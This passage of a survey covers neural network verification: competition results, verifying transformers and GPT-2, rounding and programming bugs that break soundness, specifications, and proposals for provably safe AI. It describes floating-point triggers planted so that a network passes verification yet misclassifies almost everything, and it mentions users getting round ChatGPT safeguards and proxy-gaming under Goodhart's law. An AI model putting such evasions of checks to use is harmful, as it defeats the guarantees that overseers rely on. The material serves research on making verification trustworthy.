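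The division isn't strict, though. Suman Jana, who helped create the testing tools DeepXplore and DeepTest, also co-authored β-CROWN. NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines bound propagation with techniques from logic solvers, has appeared at CAV, at the software engineering conference FSE and at NeurIPS. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) uses the zonotopes of abstract interpretation inside an optimisation method. People from formal methods also publish at AI conferences. Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, co-authored *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues), which appeared at AAAI.

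Machine learning researchers seem to have taken over the core algorithm, while formal methods researchers kept much of the work around it. The annual competition takes place alongside CAV, and many of the competing tools come from groups that work on program analysis or control systems. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) still describes the two communities as parallel pipelines, in which one trains networks to have a property and the other uses more than a dozen verifiers to prove that they have it.

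### The competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP run every tool on the same problems, using rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. The best tool on each set of problems then gets 100 points, so every set carries equal weight. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that it finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT in a field of seven in 2025.

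Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,279, far ahead of PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had an AI, Anthropic's Claude Code, write it over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new". It gave no wrong answers in the main track, where α,β-CROWN gave one. Bak is one of the competition's organisers, but so are the developers of several other tools. nnenum, an older verifier from the same group, finished eleventh, but it runs without a graphics processor and entered only about half as many problem sets.

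The methods behind the leading tools are public, so Vibecheck's result is probably due less to new ideas than to verifiers becoming easier to build. Building one used to take a research group years.

The sizes of the networks in the competition vary enormously. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the sets.

| Network | Parameters | What may vary | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | five flight readings | 186 of 186 |
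| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | two inputs | 32 of 32 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | all pixels, slightly | 160 of 200 |
| Certified-training networks | not listed | all pixels, slightly | 38 of 60 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.7 million | all pixels, by 1 to 15 steps | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |
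| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | all pixels, by 1 step | 123 of 200 |

The result for VGG-16, a full-sized photograph classifier from 2014, is less impressive than it sounds, because some of its 18 properties let only one pixel or a few change. Such a change can't switch many neurons on or off, so nearly all of them are stable and the verifier has few to split, however many weights the network has. The lattice networks are also large but have just two inputs. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth the size of VGG-16, yet no tool proved any of their properties, and all 36 settled cases were counterexamples.

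The vision transformers are the smallest image networks in the table and among the hardest to verify. They have two or three layers, compared with 12 or more in ordinary ones, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The percentage of problems solved somewhat understates what the verifiers can do, because the team that proposed the problems removed the easy ones. The team also removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples, and warns that the set may therefore not expose wrong verdicts. This makes it hard to judge ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 problems.

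### Transformers and language models

Transformers are difficult to verify because of *attention*, the step in which each word or image patch draws information from the others. The network multiplies two lists of numbers to score how relevant one item is to another, and both lists depend on the input. A product of two uncertain numbers isn't linear, so straight lines fit it less well than they fit a ReLU. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) note that ordinary zonotopes can't represent softmax precisely, and that a more expressive kind takes exponential time to evaluate with existing methods.

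Memory is another limit, because standard bound propagation keeps the weights and the coefficients of all the lines on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread them over several processors with techniques used to train large models. This should allow larger networks, but it does not tighten the bounds.

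Choosing $X$ is also harder for text. Small changes to every pixel form a simple box, but words can't be changed by 1%. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{90}$ sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. A proof is feasible only if $X$ has some structure that the verifier can exploit, such as a simple grammar that describes it.

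Researchers have nevertheless tried to verify GPT-type models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They tested whether the model's most likely next token stayed the same under small changes to the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens. They proved that this token stayed ahead of its 19 closest rivals in 45 of 50 cases, and ahead of every other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000 in 20 of the 50.

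This result is much weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. The permitted change was at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains no text except the original prompt, and the result covers no rewording. It is also not strictly a proof, because the method replaces several layers with a linear approximation, estimates the error by sampling and then doubles the estimate to be safe. A search for counterexamples found none, which is reassuring but is the kind of evidence that testing provides.

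Their results on GPT-2's first layer don't rely on sampling. They compared two attention heads in that layer (units that each compute their own attention weights), both of which earlier researchers had identified as spotting a repeated name. They proved that one head kept its focus under tiny changes in all 60 prompts, but could prove this for the other in only one prompt. Checking attention in the second layer was slow, taking about 22 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 and about 45 minutes for a version with 355 million parameters.

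*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead verifies a *circuit*, a small part of a model that performs one task, such as closing a quotation mark. The model is about the size of GPT-2 but easier to analyse, because it uses a simpler form of softmax and omits the usual normalisation steps. The circuit passed all four checks, including whether it matches the full model on the task and whether each of its connections is necessary. The proofs apply to a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, all of which a tester could simply run. A proof therefore adds most when checking robustness to small changes in the model's final internal state, the only check that covers a continuous range. On prompts outside the data used to extract them, small circuits repeatedly came close to matching the full model but did not match it exactly. For a similar task with brackets, an exact circuit had to keep all 144 attention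 heads. Duong, Le and Nguyen, of the NeuralSAT group, have also proposed ZonoGPT (2026), which they present as a step towards an abstract domain (a family of enclosing shapes) for large GPT models.

Another option is to prove how likely a bad output is. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies this to a small GPT-2 model that turns the description of a part into a sequence of operations. For each description, a program follows the possible sequences token by token and records their probabilities, and a standard tool for analysing random processes checks them against the rules. The program can't follow every branch, so the result is an interval. If the sequences it has explored account for 98% of the probability, and those that break a rule account for 3%, the true chance of a violation lies between 3% and 5%. This guarantee applies to the text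 the model produces, but it has to be computed again for every input.

The competition's own language problems cover only a small classifier and leave out the far larger language model that produces its inputs. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, then decides, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the property covers the smallest box that contains the numbers for its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 cases, of which 418 were true and 662 false. A counterexample can lie at a point in the box that no actual sentence maps to.

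## When a proof can be trusted: soundness in practice

If a car maker relies on a verifier being sound (never reporting a false property as proved), three things have to be true:

1. The algorithm is sound on paper. With exact arithmetic, its bounds contain every value the network can produce.
2. The verifier program is correct. It has no bugs that matter, and its own rounding errors do no harm.
3. The result holds for the deployed network, as computed by the software and hardware that will run it.

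Papers on verifiers usually prove the first. Most of the known failures concern the other two.

### How rounding changes a sum

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and calculates from left to right. It gets 0 for 1000 + 1 − 1000, because it rounds 1001 to 1000, but it gets 1 for 1000 − 1000 + 1.

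Real formats keep more digits, so the problem appears at larger numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) changes nothing, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1, and the same error first appears at $2^{53}$.

Every neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds of terms. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny, but they can change the predicted class when two classes have almost equal scores.

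### Inputs that break a robustness proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such near-ties on purpose. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, on small image classifiers trained to be robust. Their search has three steps:

1. Take an image for which the verifier reports robustness, and darken it until a further change of less than one part in ten million would reverse the verdict.
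2. Use the verifier to find the permitted alteration that brings the network closest to a mistake.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels (on a scale from 0 to 1) until the real network gives a wrong answer.

The final image lies inside the region that the verifier reported as safe, so the proof does not hold for the network as it runs. Jia and Rinard tested 64 images with each of five ways of computing a convolution, the main operation in image networks, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate than the others, produced counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases. In 18 cases the network already misclassified the image from step 2.

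The search moved every image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so these figures aren't an error rate for ordinary images. Even in the hardest case that succeeded, the right class led by only 0.00032 before step 3. CROWN's looser bounds provided a safety margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones.

That margin does not help if an attacker can also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network with two outputs, one fixed at $10^{-7}$ and the other a neuron that only just stays at zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN therefore reported that the first output is always larger. But rounding errors lifted the neuron above $10^{-7}$, and they found inputs that changed the answer in all five implementations. Extra layers can multiply both outputs by ten million so that they look ordinary.

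Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999 does not protect against rounding errors, because a network can magnify them by any amount. Their attack does little to weaken the guarantee for someone who trained the network and expects ordinary inputs. It matters much more to someone who faces hostile users or accepts a network from a stranger.

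### Bugs in the verifiers

Verifiers can also have ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice because if one tool reports a proof and nobody finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a verifier from the group behind Reluplex, reported proofs for every property in a set of vision transformers. The organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an outside solver.

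For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems whose answers they knew. They trained networks to misclassify a few chosen points, the planted counterexamples, but to correctly classify any nearby inputs that an attack could find. These goals conflict, so they required the network to be wrong by only a small margin at each chosen point, and they kept training on the attacks from the last 300 rounds. In two networks they measured, the planted counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, although the permitted changes were 0.2 and 0.5. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each.

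The result was 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues mixed in problems without planted counterexamples so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

Any verifier that reports a proof for one of the 206 has a bug. Three well-established verifiers did so: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Marabou reported 29 false proofs, all for networks with attention or a smooth activation function. Its developers suspected that its connection to an outside solver was to blame, but the exact cause is unknown.

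α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on the same two networks, which use average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the step from one patch to the next equals the width of a patch. When this wasn't so, it silently returned wrong bounds. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Comparing the two tools with each other would often have missed it, just as DeepXplore misses mistakes that all its networks share.

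Several developers of α,β-CROWN worked on SoundnessBench, so they were partly exposing their own errors, which makes the result more credible. No verifier reported a false proof on the 16 networks with only standard layers and ReLUs. The bugs therefore seem to cast more doubt on proofs about newly supported layers than on proofs about standard ones. But finding no false proofs in 206 cases doesn't show that a verifier is sound, especially since the verifiers often timed out.

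### The network as deployed

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that even a bug-free verifier using exact arithmetic would prove properties of a function on real numbers rather than of the deployed network, which rounds its calculations and may add numbers in a different order from run to run. They prove that if the additions can happen in any order, interval bounds computed for one order can fail to contain the result of another.

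One of their examples adds 512 ones, then $2^{53}$, then $-2^{53}$. From left to right, the total is exactly 512 in 64-bit arithmetic, and interval bounds computed in that order also give 512. If $2^{53}$ comes first, rounding removes every 1 and the total is 0.

Szász and colleagues added such sums as triggers to a classifier of handwritten digits. When the sum has an unexpected value, the network gives wrong answers, and its accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. With one trigger, the network failed on a graphics processor when it received images one at a time but worked normally with ten at a time. They ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the altered networks.

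| Trigger | Where the network failed | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, by design | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easy to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

The last row is a strict test, because none of the environments set off that trigger. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complex system might use, so a sound verifier should cover them all. That is reasonable if the network comes from someone hostile, and in that case their critique leaves very little of the guarantee, because a network can have a proof and still be wrong almost every time.

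The critique weakens proofs about honestly trained networks much less, because those networks are unlikely to contain a neuron that adds 1 to $2^{53}$. Near-ties are still a problem for them, though. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations. So verifiers' central claim, soundness, holds at best for the network in exact arithmetic.

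### Safer arithmetic

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes the bounds slightly looser. Some tools based on abstract interpretation do this, and PyRAT's developers claim that PyRAT has floating-point soundness on ordinary processors.

Covering the network's rounding errors as well is harder, because the analysis then depends on how the deployed software adds. A switch to Winograd convolution or to lower precision can invalidate the result. Jia and Rinard therefore suggest that developers state which implementations their proofs cover. In experiments by Szász and colleagues, DeepPoly and DeepZ, two verifiers that account for floating-point error, still missed two of the four triggers. The experiments produced no remedy, but Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation would be sound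 for a system that always adds in the same order, if the verifier used the same order, precision and rounding rules.

Another option is to design the network so that rounding errors can't build up. For example, if every term in a sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the total error never exceeds 0.004, rounding the result to the nearest 0.01 gives the exact answer, whatever order the terms are added in. Jia and Rinard recommend networks of this kind, but they noted in 2020 that there was much less research on training and verifying them than on training and verifying ordinary networks.

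### Stricter rules for counterexamples

When two tools disagree, the organisers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. It must supply a counterexample that they can run. Until 2026 they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem the tools are solving. Suppose a property is false only if the output reaches 1, and the highest possible output is 0.99995. A tool that reports the property as proved is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool that reports a violation is also correct, because it can submit the input that gives 0.99995.

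Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted region. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If that output violates the property exactly, the tool that found the counterexample earns full points, and any tool that reported a proof is penalised. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that reported a proof aren't penalised.

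Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so borderline verdicts are reproducible but still depend on the implementation. In effect, the organisers judge every tool against one deployment.

Their report counts "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one in the main track:

| Tool | Count | Where most of them occurred |
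|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks that encode logic puzzles (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Digits with realistic distortions (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode logic puzzles (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Planted counterexamples from the SoundnessBench project (1) |

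The table mixes two different failures, a false proof and a violation reported without valid evidence. Agate is an early tool by a single developer, David Shriver, who says a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. The numbers fit his explanation. Agate had 661 errors on the sentence classifiers, which had 662 false properties, so it probably recognised nearly all the false properties and then submitted invalid evidence.

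The totals don't show which kind of failure occurred for NeuralSAT, but the penalties are heavy in either case. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for correct answers on the sentence classifiers but lost 12,900 for 86 errors, so it scored zero on that set. Its other eight errors were on the planted counterexamples.

A low error count is also weak evidence of soundness, because the organisers can catch a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its reports that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers nevertheless credited it with 204 such results and counted only two errors. α,β-CROWN's count of one error is more reassuring, because its methods are sound in theory and it faced problems designed to expose false proofs.

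### Proof certificates

Ladner and colleagues eventually want tools to submit their proofs as well. A counterexample is easy to check, but a proof that none exists needs a *certificate*, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate program can check. If the verifier splits a problem into cases, the certificate is a tree in which each branch ends with an argument that no counterexample exists in that case.

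The checking program can be much simpler than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex library for several platforms and considers proving its code correct nearly infeasible. It reports the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. Marabou also has a checker, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that this checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect the check too.

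Proof certificates can be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of branches may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that removes steps the final argument never uses, which cut proofs to about a tenth of their size on several sets of problems. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes its proofs in a standard format for logic solvers, so that an independent program can check them. The verifier produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. The paper also reports that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs at all.

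A certificate can expose a bug like the one in auto_LiRPA, provided the checker interprets the network's layers correctly. It does not protect against the triggers Szász and colleagues built because, like the proof, it applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic.

Most of the evidence so far about whether verifiers are correct comes from testing. The competition is a form of differential testing. SoundnessBench provides a test oracle by planting the answers, and the competition's logic-puzzle networks provide one by using formulas whose answers are known in advance. ACT runs networks on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the bounds it computed.

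Proof checkers need testing too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build formally verified checkers for logic solvers. Mutation testing of an earlier design showed that a version with two exit commands swapped still passed formal verification, even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof.

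## What to prove: the problem of specification

A correct proof is of little use if it proves the wrong statement. For most tasks people give to neural networks, nobody knows how to write a full specification.

### Why local robustness became the default

To prove that a car's camera network recognises every pedestrian, engineers would have to define which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. Local robustness spares them this. It requires only an image $x$, its class $c$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on how far each pixel may change. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a specification in the VNN-COMP competition describes the counterexamples. For robustness, the verifier therefore looks for an image $x'$ with

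$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every pixel } i \quad\text{and}\quad f_j(x') \ge f_c(x') \;\text{ for some class } j \ne c.$$

If there is no such image, the network is robust at $x$. Nothing in the formula is specific to pedestrians, so it works equally well for road signs or tumours, and a short script can turn 10,000 labelled photographs into 10,000 specifications. The permitted images also form a box, which suits bound propagation.

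Like a metamorphic relation, robustness is only a partial specification, and a network can satisfy it and still be dangerous. Suppose a network reads the distance to an obstacle and should brake exactly when that distance is below 10 metres. A network that never brakes is robust at every distance and for every $\epsilon$, because its output never changes. But one that follows the rule is not robust at 10.2 metres with $\epsilon = 0.5$, because the permitted range includes 9.8 metres, where it correctly brakes. Taking $c$ from a human label would expose the network that never brakes at 8 metres, for example, but each proof would then cover only the inputs within $\epsilon$ of one labelled example.

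Engineers can't close the gaps by requiring robustness around every possible image. A long enough chain of tiny changes leads from any photograph to any other, so if no step may change the answer, the network must give every photograph the same answer. Requiring robustness is sensible for changes of one or two brightness levels to a clear photograph, where it protects against an attacker who tampers slightly with the image. It gives much less protection to a pedestrian in an unusual coat, whose image differs from every training image by far more than $\epsilon$.

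### Specifying the whole system

If the network's task is too hard to define, engineers can specify something else. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, start from what a traditional verification tool needs: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and a property $\Phi$. The tool determines whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ when it runs in $E$. They name five challenges for systems that use AI:

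1. modelling an environment that is full of uncertainty;
2. specifying what learned components should do;
3. modelling a system that changes as it learns;
4. building tools that are fast enough for training, testing and verification, including tools that answer with quantities instead of yes or no;
5. designing systems to be correct from the start.

A device driver's environment is manageable because the driver exchanges a fixed set of signals with the rest of the computer. Engineers can let those signals arrive in any order the rules permit. This usually includes more behaviour than can really occur, which is safe because the proof still covers every real case. For a car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may not even be able to list the relevant variables. If they assume every pedestrian might do anything physically possible, the verifier will report a crash for any car that moves. Seshia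 and colleagues warn that such false alarms could make verification useless in practice. The alternative is to learn a model of human behaviour from data, but then the proof depends on how good the data are.

In "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence," Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry conclude that it may be impossible to write a specification for a module that distinguishes people from other objects. They propose specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead. For example, a requirement that the vehicle keep a minimum distance from every object while moving is easy to state and doesn't refer to any learned component.

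This helps a lot but doesn't remove the difficulty. The car estimates distances with its sensors, and if the camera network misses a pedestrian, all the estimated distances may still look safe. A proof about the car therefore needs an assumption about how often, and in what conditions, the network misses people. Testers can estimate that from data without defining a pedestrian, but only for conditions like those in the data. The distance rule is also incomplete, since a car that never moves satisfies it.

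To handle uncertain assumptions, Seshia and colleagues suggest that designers look for a set of assumptions $A$ about the environment that is sufficient for $\Phi$ and that the car can check while it drives. If the proof assumes dry roads and the sensors detect ice, the car can determine that the guarantee no longer applies. By 2017 they had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

### A language for specifications

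The specification also has to be in a language that verifiers can read, and most of the field uses VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, a query was a list of inequalities about a network's inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies four faults in that version. It had no formal syntax, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Users could not state whether they meant real numbers or a particular floating-point format. And it had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove that a tool answered the query in the file.

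Version 2.0 fixes these faults. The new features let users state properties that compare several runs or several networks:

| Property | What the verifier searches for | Feature it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | two inputs where raising one value lowers an output that should rise | two copies of one network |
| Global robustness | any two nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than a set amount | two copies of one network |
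| Equivalence after compression | an input on which the original and the smaller-format network differ too much | two networks with the same structure |
| Internal behaviour | an input that produces a forbidden combination of hidden and output values | access to hidden layers |

Monotonicity is often closer to what people want than robustness is. A lender might require that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Under version 1.0, users could check such properties only by merging copies of the network into one large network. They therefore verified a different file from the one they deployed, and the verifier could not reuse bounds computed for one copy on the other. In version 2.0, users can declare that two networks are identical, or that they share a structure but have different weights.

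Ladner and colleagues report that every set of problems in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format. Most tools could read most of it and used the old format for the rest. The semantics still has a gap, because a query refers to a network stored in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics of its own. Roy and colleagues work around this by listing what a network format must define and building the language on that list. A query will therefore have an exact meaning once someone has defined ONNX precisely. A working group started on part of that definition in 2024 but had announced no release date by 2026.

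The new language also does not make "pedestrian" any easier to define. Its assertions still consist of additions, multiplications and comparisons of numbers in the networks, joined by "and" and "or". A user could declare a second network that detects pedestrians and require the first to agree with it, but the proof would show only that the two networks agree.

### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

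Some researchers want to prove much more than properties of a single network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The 17 co-authors include Seshia, Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their argument has five premises:

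1. Tests alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe enough.
2. People can build a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, that is accurate enough for the purpose.
3. They can write a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable.
4. A *verifier* can show that the system meets the specification in the world model.
5. A guarantee relative to a model is still worth having.

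The guarantee need not be an absolute proof. If $W$ is a set of world models that the developers consider possible, the verifier may show that

$$P_w(\text{the system violates } \Phi) \le p \quad \text{for every } w \in W,$$

where $p = 0$ corresponds to a full proof. The world model is what distinguishes this from ordinary network verification. A proof about outputs could show that a medical system never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug. Whether 50 milligrams harms the patient depends on the patient, so a proof of that needs a model of the patient too.

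The first premise is the least controversial. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They also give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing help. This is fairly weak evidence that the car fails less than once in a million miles, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

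A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had made the stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. They argue that however intelligent a system is, it can't prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and cheap, simple machines can check its proofs. They therefore want powerful hardware to run only programs that carry a proof of compliance. Proof-carrying code goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs, while humans, with AI help, keep control of the specifications.

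If "guaranteed" means "proved", their claim is close to true by definition. It doesn't follow that all other safeguards will fail, or that anyone can produce the proofs they want.

### Modelling the world

The second premise has drawn the most criticism, because proofs apply to symbols and the dangers are physical. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Verification could rule out certain faults in the program, but it could not show that the landing would succeed, because that also depended on the parachute, the weather and the ground. Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it will never hurt anyone, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

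The dispute is sharpest over DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro envisage synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety, and design software that produces only molecules provably safe for humans. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of the property-based testing library Hypothesis, responds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple bacterium, and a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

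But Dalrymple and colleagues ask for something much narrower, a machine that provably cannot synthesise certain pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine checks every order against it, which seems feasible. These measures would not stop someone from making a new pathogen that isn't on the list or replacing the machine's parts. The critics' objection holds for the broad proposal but applies only weakly to this one.

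Omohundro's reply to such criticism is that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems so that they are easy to verify. Nor does a proof always require a simulation. Take a weight of mass $m$ on an ideal spring of stiffness $k$, with position $x$ and velocity $v$. Its energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

never changes, so the weight can never move further than $\sqrt{2E/k}$ from its resting point. One line of algebra covers all of the future. Omohundro adds that physicists already know the laws that govern everything at everyday energies, and that engineers have sound simplified models built on them.

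The spring illustrates what proofs can do for machines, and control engineers use similar arguments to show that a robot or drone stays in a safe region. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for a conversation between a chatbot and a lonely teenager. Knowing the laws of physics isn't enough either, since, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

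One proposal is to model people as *nondeterministic*. The model contains a set of actions a person might take, rather than a prediction of which one they will take, and the proof has to cover the whole set. This keeps the model readable and avoids overstating what is known about human behavior. However, if the set is large, almost no useful system will pass, which is the problem Seshia and colleagues described in 2017.

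Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can take the model's own uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million and one step per second, this comes to about 92% after a day and 55% after a week. Somebody has to estimate $\epsilon$ from experience.

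They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. This is probably their weakest reply, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. And the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can check.

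Their last reply, which is better, is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and building a world model at least makes developers write them down. Hatfield-Dodds sees less benefit in this, arguing that the formal approach only moves the problem, because developers must now convince everyone that the model matches reality. They might do better to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Whether a formal model is worth building probably depends on the system. For a computer chip or a compiler, the model is small and engineers can check it. For society as a whole, a formal model could easily take more work than a careful informal analysis and leave out more.

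Even a perfect model of a system describes only its design, but users depend on the particular machine they are using. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't see whether it is the system in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to solve this with tamper-resistant hardware that checks proofs before it acts. This hardware is smaller and more stable to inspect than an AI model, but it is still a physical object that inspectors have to trust.

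### Writing the safety specification

The third premise holds for only some of the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give. When an AI system translates a program from C to Rust, the specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one has no security holes of certain named kinds. This is hard to prove in general, but its meaning is clear. For a self-driving car, they suggest a ranked list of rules, formal models of the traffic situations the car should handle, and monitors that check whether the assumptions hold. If the assumptions fail, a backup system takes over and has to satisfy only a shorter list of rules. The proposed specification for a medical system, to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, states the goal in English and leaves nearly all of the formal work undone.

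Words such as "harm" have no agreed formal definition. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need to model what people do with the advice. They could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A substitute that is easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until a system optimises it. The system may then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

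Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with properties that are easier to state, such as requiring valid credentials to log in to a computer. Even these properties need to be specified carefully. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that the missiles could not launch without the code would have been correct, but it would not have ruled out an unauthorised launch, because the code was easy to guess.

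### Scale, and what there is to verify

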